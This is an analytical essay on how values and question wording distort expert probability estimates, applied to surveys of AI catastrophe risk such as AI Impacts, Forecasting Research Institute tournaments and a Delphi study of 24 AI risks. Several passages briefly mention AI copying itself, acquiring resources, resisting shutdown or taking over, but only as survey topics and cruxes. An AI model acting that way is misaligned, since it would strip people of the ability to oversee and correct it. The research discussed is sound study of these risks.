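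Experts' feelings about a hazard can also affect how risky they judge it to be. Slovic and colleagues asked British toxicologists to rate 30 chemicals and similar items from bad to good, then to judge the risk from a tiny exposure, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. All the risks should have been low. Yet for 95 of the 97 toxicologists, the worse they felt about a chemical, the riskier they tended to judge even this exposure. Some may have had a good reason, such as doubting the regulator's threshold for a notorious chemical. Most of this research is also limited because it measures judgments of "risk" rather than probability, so the ratings mix factual and value judgments.

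Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn avoided that problem in 2009 by asking for probabilities. They showed people a grid of coloured cells that represented the chance of an event directly, so that everyone had the same evidence. People gave a higher probability when the event was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral. However, the effect appeared for events that someone could do something about, so we can't conclude that dread always inflates probability estimates.

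Severity also affects how people read probability words. In a 2011 study using environmental risks and IPCC-style wording, Harris and Corner found that people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a worse outcome. This is hard to test because terrible events also tend to be rare, and people read "likely" as a lower number when they think an event is rare. Tact may be part of the explanation. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert found that patients who hear they will "possibly" go deaf may suspect the doctor of softening bad news, and so adjust the probability upward. Even when an expert reports a probability without bias, then, readers' fears can lead them to interpret it as higher. Printing the number next to the word helps, but people still react to how the number is framed. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, describe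 an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some saw the chances of surviving, and others saw the same data as chances of dying. The share who chose radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and doctors were just as susceptible.

Kunreuther and Slovic draw a stronger conclusion, that there is no such thing as "real risk". They argue that an engineer's estimate of the chance of a nuclear accident depends on models and judgments at every stage, so the public should help decide how to assess risks. Their evidence supports public involvement in choosing what to measure. But it doesn't show that all estimates are equally good once that choice is made, because whether a reactor melts down next year doesn't depend on how anyone has framed the question.

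Values can also affect how people judge new evidence. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one that they don't. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half the students, but both sides still found the study that supported their view more convincing. Students on both sides also reported that their views had become more extreme. That last result now looks less certain, because Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no such backlash in large survey experiments on similar questions, including one on capital punishment.

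An experiment by Scott Plous, described in the same review, is closer to AI. He gave people accounts of a nuclear breakdown that hadn't led to a catastrophe. Supporters of the technology felt safer afterward and opponents felt less safe, presumably because supporters saw that the safeguards had worked and opponents saw that something had gone wrong. Neither response has to be irrational. MacCoun points out that some readings of evidence that look biased are defensible if people make their assumptions explicit. Because two experts may draw opposite conclusions from the same AI incident, it is worth asking each of them beforehand what would count as good news.

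### The expert who errs on the safe side

An expert can distort a probability by trying to be responsible, even without wishful thinking or dread. Suppose a ministry asks her how many people a certain kind of cyberattack would kill, and wants one number. She thinks there is an even chance that the true figure is below 200, and a 90% chance that it is below 1,000. She also thinks underestimating does nine times as much harm as overestimating for each death the estimate is off by, because an unprepared hospital is worse than an idle one.

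Now suppose she starts at 200 and considers adding one. If the true figure is higher than 200, this saves her 9 units of harm. If it isn't, it costs her 1. Since each case has a probability of one half, she expects to save 4.5 and lose 0.5, so she raises her answer. She should keep going until the two sides balance. If F is the probability that the true figure is no higher than her answer, that happens when

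9 × (1 − F) = 1 × F, so F = 0.9

Her answer is therefore 1,000, the 90th percentile of her distribution. The same calculation works for other values. The expert's beliefs about the attack are the same in every row of the table.

| Harm from underestimating, compared with overestimating | Percentile she reports | Deaths she reports |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as great | 10th | 40 |
| Equal | 50th | 200 |
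| Three times as great | 75th | 470 |
| Nine times as great | 90th | 1,000 |

A ministry that received these four answers from four experts would probably think the experts disagreed about cyberattacks. It might commission more research, which couldn't make their answers agree. If it mistook the 1,000 for a best guess and planned for five times as many deaths to be safe, it would be preparing for 5,000. If the expert's estimate followed a typical skewed distribution (a lognormal one), she would put the chance of more than 5,000 deaths at only about 1 in 200. Toxicologists also build in caution when they use safety factors, but they do so openly.

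Values can also influence an expert's answer when the question asks for a probability. If an expert finds three models equally plausible, and the models give a disaster probabilities of 1%, 2% and 12%, her probability should be the average, 5%. If she reports 12% to be on the safe side, her answer looks like a forecast but includes a value judgment. Harris and colleagues suggested that something like this explains the results of their experiment with the coloured grids. People may give higher probabilities for terrible events because they sense that an underestimate would be a worse mistake than an overestimate.

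### Asking better questions

The simplest protection is to replace loaded terms with a precisely defined event, such as "an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 10,000 people before 2035". People can still argue over what counts as AI-assisted, so careful question writers also specify who will decide.

Asking for a full distribution solves most of the problem shown in the table. If the expert gives her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the ministry can see that 200 is her median and 1,000 is her cautious figure, then decide how cautious to be. She then doesn't have to build caution into a single estimate on the ministry's behalf. Analysts can also ask her how she would weigh the two kinds of error, so that she can state her value judgment separately.

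Scoring gives experts a reason to be honest. The commonest rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 10% and says so, she expects a score of 0.09. If she says 30% to alarm people, she expects a worse score of 0.13. Rules with this property are called *proper*. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of the square wouldn't be proper, because someone who believed 10% would do best by reporting zero.

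A proper scoring rule doesn't make forecasters well informed. Using one also assumes that they care about their scores and not about what readers will do with their forecasts.

### What the nuclear regulator asks of its experts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces this problem when it assesses earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear sites in the eastern United States, one for the regulator and one for the industry, produced very different estimates of the hazard. In the regulator's study, one expert's unusual model of how the ground shakes strongly influenced the averages. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated and concluded in 1997 that many of the worst pitfalls were in the procedure for using experts rather than in the earth science.

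The procedure named after it separates two roles that experts usually combine. *Proponents* argue for a particular model at a workshop. *Evaluators* question them, examine the data and then build a distribution meant to cover what the regulator's guidance calls the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". A geologist who is sure that a fault can't produce an earthquake above magnitude 7 can say so as a proponent. As an evaluator, she has to give weight to a colleague's defensible case for 7.5, even if she doesn't believe it. Peer reviewers watch the whole process and can object while it can still be changed.

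The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) procedure, used to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites, requires evaluators to justify every weight they assign by the evidence and not by the consequences for the reactor. This makes it harder for an evaluator to let her own caution affect the estimate. The regulator decides afterward how strong the reactor must be. The procedure has four levels of effort, and the Yucca Mountain project used the most demanding one in the 1990s.

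The method requires someone to decide which interpretations are defensible and who will evaluate them, and a narrow choice of evaluators could produce a narrow distribution. The elaborate versions also take years. No one has shown by experiment that the estimates are more accurate than those from a simpler method, because the earthquakes that matter most are so rare. Seismologists do have some physical checks. For example, a precariously balanced rock that has stood near a site for thousands of years shows that the ground there has not shaken hard enough in that time to topple it.

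An AI version could ask evaluators to represent the defensible views on, for example, whether training can produce a system that resists shutdown. This would probably be useful, but AI experts disagree about much more basic things than seismologists do, including what kind of evidence is relevant, so the choice of evaluators could easily determine the answer.

### Events that nobody can score

Scoring helps least with the AI questions that people most want answered. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a particular kind of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. A government that will act if the chance exceeds 0.2% needs to know which expert is right. But even if the true chance is 1% a year, there is a 37% probability that 100 years will pass without a catastrophe. Rejecting the second expert's estimate at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 years without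 a catastrophe, and AI systems won't stay the same for even three years.

The Brier score also gives experts little incentive to report small probabilities accurately. An expert who believes 0.1% and reports 1% adds (0.009)², or about 0.00008, to her expected score. If she thinks the higher number might persuade a government to act, no sensible reward for accuracy will outweigh that. Other proper scoring rules punish errors about rare events more heavily, but no rule can be applied until the outcome is known. For a forecast about 2060, that may be after the forecaster's career has ended, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded.

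Organisers can score the same experts on nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a particular test next year. This reveals who is careless or overconfident, but someone good at predicting test results may have no special insight into catastrophes. Ezra Karger and colleagues have proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say about the same question. It works for distant events because it doesn't require a known outcome, and it discourages forecasters from exaggerating when they don't expect the other group to do the same. But if both groups lean toward caution for the same reason, it will reward their shared bias.

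## Surveys that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe

In the best-known estimate of AI risk, the typical AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Nobody can score such a forecast yet, so it matters who gave it and exactly what they were estimating. The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

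### Four wordings

Grace and colleagues first asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

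| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" effect, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

All four are mixed questions. "Extremely bad" is a value judgment with one example attached, so each respondent had to decide whether, say, a permanent world dictatorship counts. In the other three, "permanent" is mostly factual, but "severe" is not. To apply "similarly", respondents also had to decide how much loss of power is about as bad as everybody dying. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues describe all the results together as the chance of outcomes "as bad as human extinction". But a respondent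 who counted the dictatorship as extremely bad may not think it is as bad as extinction.

The medians are similar, but they are probabilities of different events, because only the first question assumes that the machines exist. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that they will exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10% to the first question and about 5% to the second.

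The median in the third row is twice the median in the second. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than the event in the second row. But the answers are less irrational than they look, because different people answered the two questions and most people give round numbers. The median rose from 5% to 10% because the share of people answering 10% or more was four percentage points higher, and a difference that small could be chance.

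The averages are more puzzling. The mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" effect but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment in the second row. If everyone thought that such disempowerment was extremely bad, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, because the first question assumes the existence of the machines most likely to cause it. Some respondents may have imagined a disempowerment that was not so bad, or people may give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among five boxes. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

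Answers are also hard to compare when the question is reused elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that adapted the second wording. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. It could have been higher because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, answered in bands, saw slightly different wording, or replied more than two years later.

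### The critics and Katja Grace's replies

Most of the published criticism has been about who answered. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

Some critics thought that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions, because only about a quarter answered the version about the next 100 years. Grace explained that the survey assigned three versions at random, and that 95% of respondents answered one of them. She calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped these questions were all among the least worried.

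Others objected that only 15% of the people invited took part. Grace thinks this is normal for such a large survey, and notes that a similar survey in 2025 got 4%. A low response rate matters most if worried people are more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Some bias remained. For example, women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population surveyed.

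The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is Grace's best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts aren't responsible for the result. But it also makes the number less impressive as a forecast, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. Grace says the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do that well.

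Critics also asked whether the survey might have been biased to please its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replied that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it for a funder.

These replies deal fairly well with the question of who answered, but Grace concedes more about what the answers mean. She writes that it is unclear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. She therefore warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

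AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the list of posts on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026 did not include them.

### Defining catastrophe by numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has mostly avoided words like "severe". In its 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

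The institute then tried to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" in 2023 between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing by video call. They defined "existential catastrophe" slightly more broadly than extinction, to include a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its size in 2022.

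At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing political attention to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

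Participants also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. When each concerned participant was paired with a sceptic, the median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart. They expected the answer to narrow that gap only to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

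A typical good crux shows why the expected change is so small. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. The discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while its absence would raise it to 29.7%. These average out to her original 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The concerned participant will therefore probably end up slightly more worried, while the sceptic may not react at all. For example, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of an AI catastrophe to 2% if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI safe accepted a theoretical solution. The median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

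### Did they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe?

Everyone used the same numerical definition, so differences in values shouldn't have affected whether a given future counted. Rosenberg and colleagues used broader events to test whether the participants agreed more about other disasters. In the table, "any bad outcome" means that AI or its misuse causes extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

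| Event | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 5 |
| Any bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Broadening the event brought the two groups much closer as a ratio, but not in percentage points. Both measures fell only when the period was also extended to 1,000 years. So the disagreement seems to be mostly factual, and much of it is about timing. The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically valuable thinking by 2100. But they disagreed about how soon it would surpass humans at everything, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how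 well society would respond. (With only 11 people on each side, all of these medians are rough.)

The definition affected at least one forecast. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had shifted some of the probability from an existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". The AI Impacts wording includes disempowerment, so the same shift might not have changed their answer to that question.

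The sceptics' comments also show that people can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### When the format changes the answer

Even when a question defines the catastrophe precisely, people's estimates can vary greatly with how it is asked. The institute also asked college graduates about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example,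 which was worth buying at a probability of 0.2% or more, would be well worth buying at 5% but not at 1 in 20 million.

Grace doubts that researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. This is reasonable evidence for Grace's view, although people who expect a disaster also have more reason to think about it. The study of college graduates needs repeating on AI researchers before anyone can say how far its result applies to them. It also changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format mattered more, or which format gives more accurate estimates.

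A single number can also hide how little a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. Two people with this same information could give different chances of rolling a star. One might say one in six, counting only the star they know about, and the other four in six, counting every side that could have a star. An expert who says 5% could be reasoning in either way, so asking for a lower and an upper figure would be more informative.

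### What the expert panel asks

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of its early questions were about measurable quantities, such as the share of American working hours that involve generative AI or the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which covered AI's overall effect on society, when human-level AI will arrive, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

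Questions like these can expose mistakes quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, although the test's problems change over time. This suggests treating the experts' predictions about timing with caution, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, since faster progress could also bring better safeguards.

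Even careful question writers can confuse the share of people who will hold an opinion with the probability of an event. The panel's question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each description best matched reality. The institute at first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is almost certain of moderate progress might still expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

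### Tools or agents

How people picture AI also affects how dangerous they think it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

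These beliefs are mostly about matters of fact, and AI safety researchers differed greatly from their colleagues on them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while academics gave it an average of 2.93.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with the arguments. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least concerned people tended to know least about such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would help, and they might, but people who already think the risk is small have little reason to read about it. The institute's sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views. Field's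 sample is also small, with a response rate of 10%, and most of its few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Some of the survey's statements combine facts and values. For example, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are "overstated", and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent because someone may think the chance of catastrophe is 1%, believe that newspapers make it sound like 30%, and consider 1% enough to worry about.

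### Two people who predict the same future

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Some participants added that they wouldn't necessarily see this displacement as bad. In a summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

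Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree completely about what AI will have done by 2100:

| Future | Probability | Does Ana call it a catastrophe? | Does Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs most institutions for good, and people live comfortably | 60% | Yes | No |
| Humans remain in charge | 35% | No | No |
| AI kills almost everyone | 5% | Yes | Yes |

If a survey asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe, Ana will answer 65% and Ben 5%, even though they don't disagree about any facts. Their answers differ because Ana thinks that people who can no longer govern themselves have lost what matters most, while Ben thinks they have only handed off a tedious task.

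New evidence can make the confusion worse. Suppose Ana and Ben both learn that governments are likely to keep final decisions in human hands, and each moves 30 percentage points of probability from the first future to the second. Ana's answer falls to 35%, while Ben's stays at 5%. An analyst looking for cruxes might conclude that Ben ignored the news, although he changed his expectations by the same amount as Ana.

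Matching answers can also hide a disagreement, as with the two respondents who both rated an AI risk at 7. A third forecaster, Carla, might give the same answer as Ana, 65%, because she thinks AI will probably kill almost everyone.

The institute's definition of existential catastrophe would fix the mismatch between Ana and Ben. Both would answer 5%, assuming that fewer than a million people survive the third future. But it does so by leaving out the future that worries Ana most. It would be better to describe that future and ask about its probability and its value separately:

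1. How likely is it that by 2100 AI systems will make the final decisions in most governments, courts and large companies, with no practical way for humans to overrule them?
2. Suppose this happens, and people are on average as satisfied with their lives as they are today. How good or bad would it be, if 0 is the world as it is now and −100 is human extinction?

Ana might answer 60% and −80, and Ben 60% and +10. Their separate answers show that they agree on the probability, so more research on AI won't settle their argument. Researchers can also put the first question to experts and the second to a much wider group.

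"Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague, but it covers disasters that no survey writer has imagined. The rewritten question leaves those out because it lists only described events, so its probabilities may add up to less than the probability the respondent gives to a catastrophe of any kind. The organisers could add a final item for any other outcome the respondent would rate below −50, but that item would again mix a factual question with a value question.

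Ratings also depend on the details of an outcome. A reader of the institute's summary on the LessWrong forum asked whether AI had "displaced" humans who deferred to AI advisers that really did represent their interests. Ana might rate that future at −10, and one in which AI seized power by force at −90. Each version needs its own pair of questions, which would make a survey longer, and the AI Impacts survey already took about 15 minutes. The rating scale also fixes extinction at −100 for everyone, so it can't show whether Ana thinks extinction is worse than Ben does.

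Changing the wording would also prevent comparison with earlier years. AI Impacts has asked about "extremely bad" outcomes since 2016, and the median has been 5% every time. It could keep the old question and give the new pair of questions to a random subset of respondents, which would show how much of the spread in the old answers comes from values.

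## A Delphi study of 24 AI risks, question by question

AI Impacts let its respondents decide what counts as "extremely bad". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead gave everyone the same table of harms, with numbers where possible, and asked how likely each level of harm was for each of 24 kinds of risk, from scams to weapons. The core team works at the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group.

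The study used the Delphi method, a multi-round survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

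| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

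"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm, for example by deceiving people or designing weapons, whether through misuse, accident or goals of its own. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

The 21.5% is an average of the experts' probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *AI Priority Risk View* describes such figures as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but that would be a different measure, because the experts didn't have to choose a single level. An average can also hide disagreement. If eight experts say 2% and two say 60%, the average is 13.6%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in the study did disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

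These 18 risks overlap. Some are causes of harm, such as competition and governance failure, and others are kinds of harm. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to so many other problems. A war started by badly tested autonomous weapons could count under at least four headings. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) rightly warns against combining the probabilities into one figure.

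### A million deaths or $100 billion

The table of harms has ten columns, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. An outcome is catastrophic if it meets any one of several thresholds, such as more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The question of whether AI will cause harm past one of these thresholds is therefore mostly factual. The value judgment is in the table, where all entries in the same row count as equally bad.

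If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, which is roughly what US agencies assume, then a million deaths are as bad as losing $10 trillion. That is 100 times the financial threshold. The two thresholds are equally bad only for someone who values a death at $100,000. Even in 1986, the managers who compared American nuclear waste sites used $4 million for a member of the public. The mismatch is also larger for catastrophes than for the two levels below:

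| Level | Starts at (deaths) | Starts at (financial loss) | Value per death that would make these equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, and each death is valued at $10 million, then lock-in is 10,000 times as bad as a $100 billion loss, but both count as "catastrophic".

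MIT FutureTech also published the instructions to experts, which were to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. So the answer can depend on whichever threshold is easiest to reach, which for fraud is surely the financial one. An expert on fraud wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

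Suppose ten experts rate AI-enabled fraud. Nine are thinking about deaths and give catastrophe a 1% chance. The tenth expects scams to cost more than $100 billion and gives it a 95% chance. The average is 10.4%, which puts fraud on the list of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, although nobody on the panel thinks it is at all likely to kill a million people.

The financial threshold can't explain everything, though. One expert wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceed it, which implies an answer close to 100%, but the average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Most of the panel must have either thought AI's share of the losses was smaller or had something much worse than financial losses in mind, but the ratings don't show which.

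The threshold was originally even lower, at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after people testing the survey objected and because losses from some risks already exceed $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is above the severe range but below the catastrophic one. One of the experts asked where to put such losses.

Another expert asked whether "harm" meant everything that goes wrong when people use AI, or only what goes worse than it would have without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are, so they miss transplants. If the only alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, the formula may have done them little extra harm.

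The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This describes the scale fairly because of the "or", but a reader could easily conclude that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths. The survey had no separate question about deaths.

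### Who should act, who can act and who causes the harm

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible each of seven groups is for addressing each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the group should lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). Obligation is a value question and the other two are mostly factual, but the experts had to give one rating for all three.

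A regulator might deserve 5 for obligation, 3 for capability and 1 for causal influence, while a cloud computing company deserves 1, 5 and 3. Both average 3, but a legislator would want to give the regulator more staff and the company a legal duty.

The comments suggest experts weighed the parts differently. One rated governments "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that nobody says judges are responsible for crimes. Another thought governments were extremely responsible because protecting the public ultimately falls on them. These two could agree about every fact, and even about what governments should do, because the first was mainly thinking about who deals with the harm directly.

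Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the factual parts from the value parts. They think the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which is plausible, but some of it looks factual. One expert doubted that cloud companies could do anything about biased AI without giving up their customers' privacy. Another replied that these companies control which models and bias checks their customers can get, and at what price. Research could help settle how much these companies can do.

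Very high ratings are less ambiguous, because a group can average 5 only if it scores 5 on every part. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, while people affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3. That contrast would probably hold under any reasonable weighting of the three parts, though the order of the groups in the middle might change.

### Cost-effective for whom?

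In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI", but the scenario doesn't specify whose costs count. A safety test that costs a company $1 billion and saves the public $10 billion is cost-effective for society, but not for the company unless it would have had to pay for the damage. If the test saves lives instead of money, whether it is cost-effective also depends on how much a life is worth.

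Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, and the comments show that some did. An expert on dangerous capabilities pictured controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release. An expert on the loss of human autonomy pictured low-cost steps such as takedowns and labels showing where content came from. Another objected to the word "cost-effective" itself, arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't cut costs on safety.

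The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore averages forecasts about different policies. The fall in expected severity for all 24 risks is also unsurprising, since a measure that achieved nothing wouldn't be cost-effective. The size of the falls could be more informative, but Saeri and colleagues note that the biggest risks may have fallen furthest because they are easier to reduce, because work on them has already begun, or because they had further to fall.

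The wording also creates a problem for their conclusion that much more action is needed because several risks stay high even with mitigations. If "cost-effective" covers every measure worth its cost to society, any further measure costs more than it is worth. Their argument works only if the experts had a narrower set of measures in mind, such as what companies would do at their own expense or what governments could pass easily. People testing the survey took the phrase to mean realistic steps in the near term, which gives the argument some support.

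### Two rankings of overreliance

All 272 experts could also pick up to three risks from the full list that they were "most concerned about causing harm" over the five years. This question mixes fact and value. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI too much, came eighth, though it ranked 20th by average severity.

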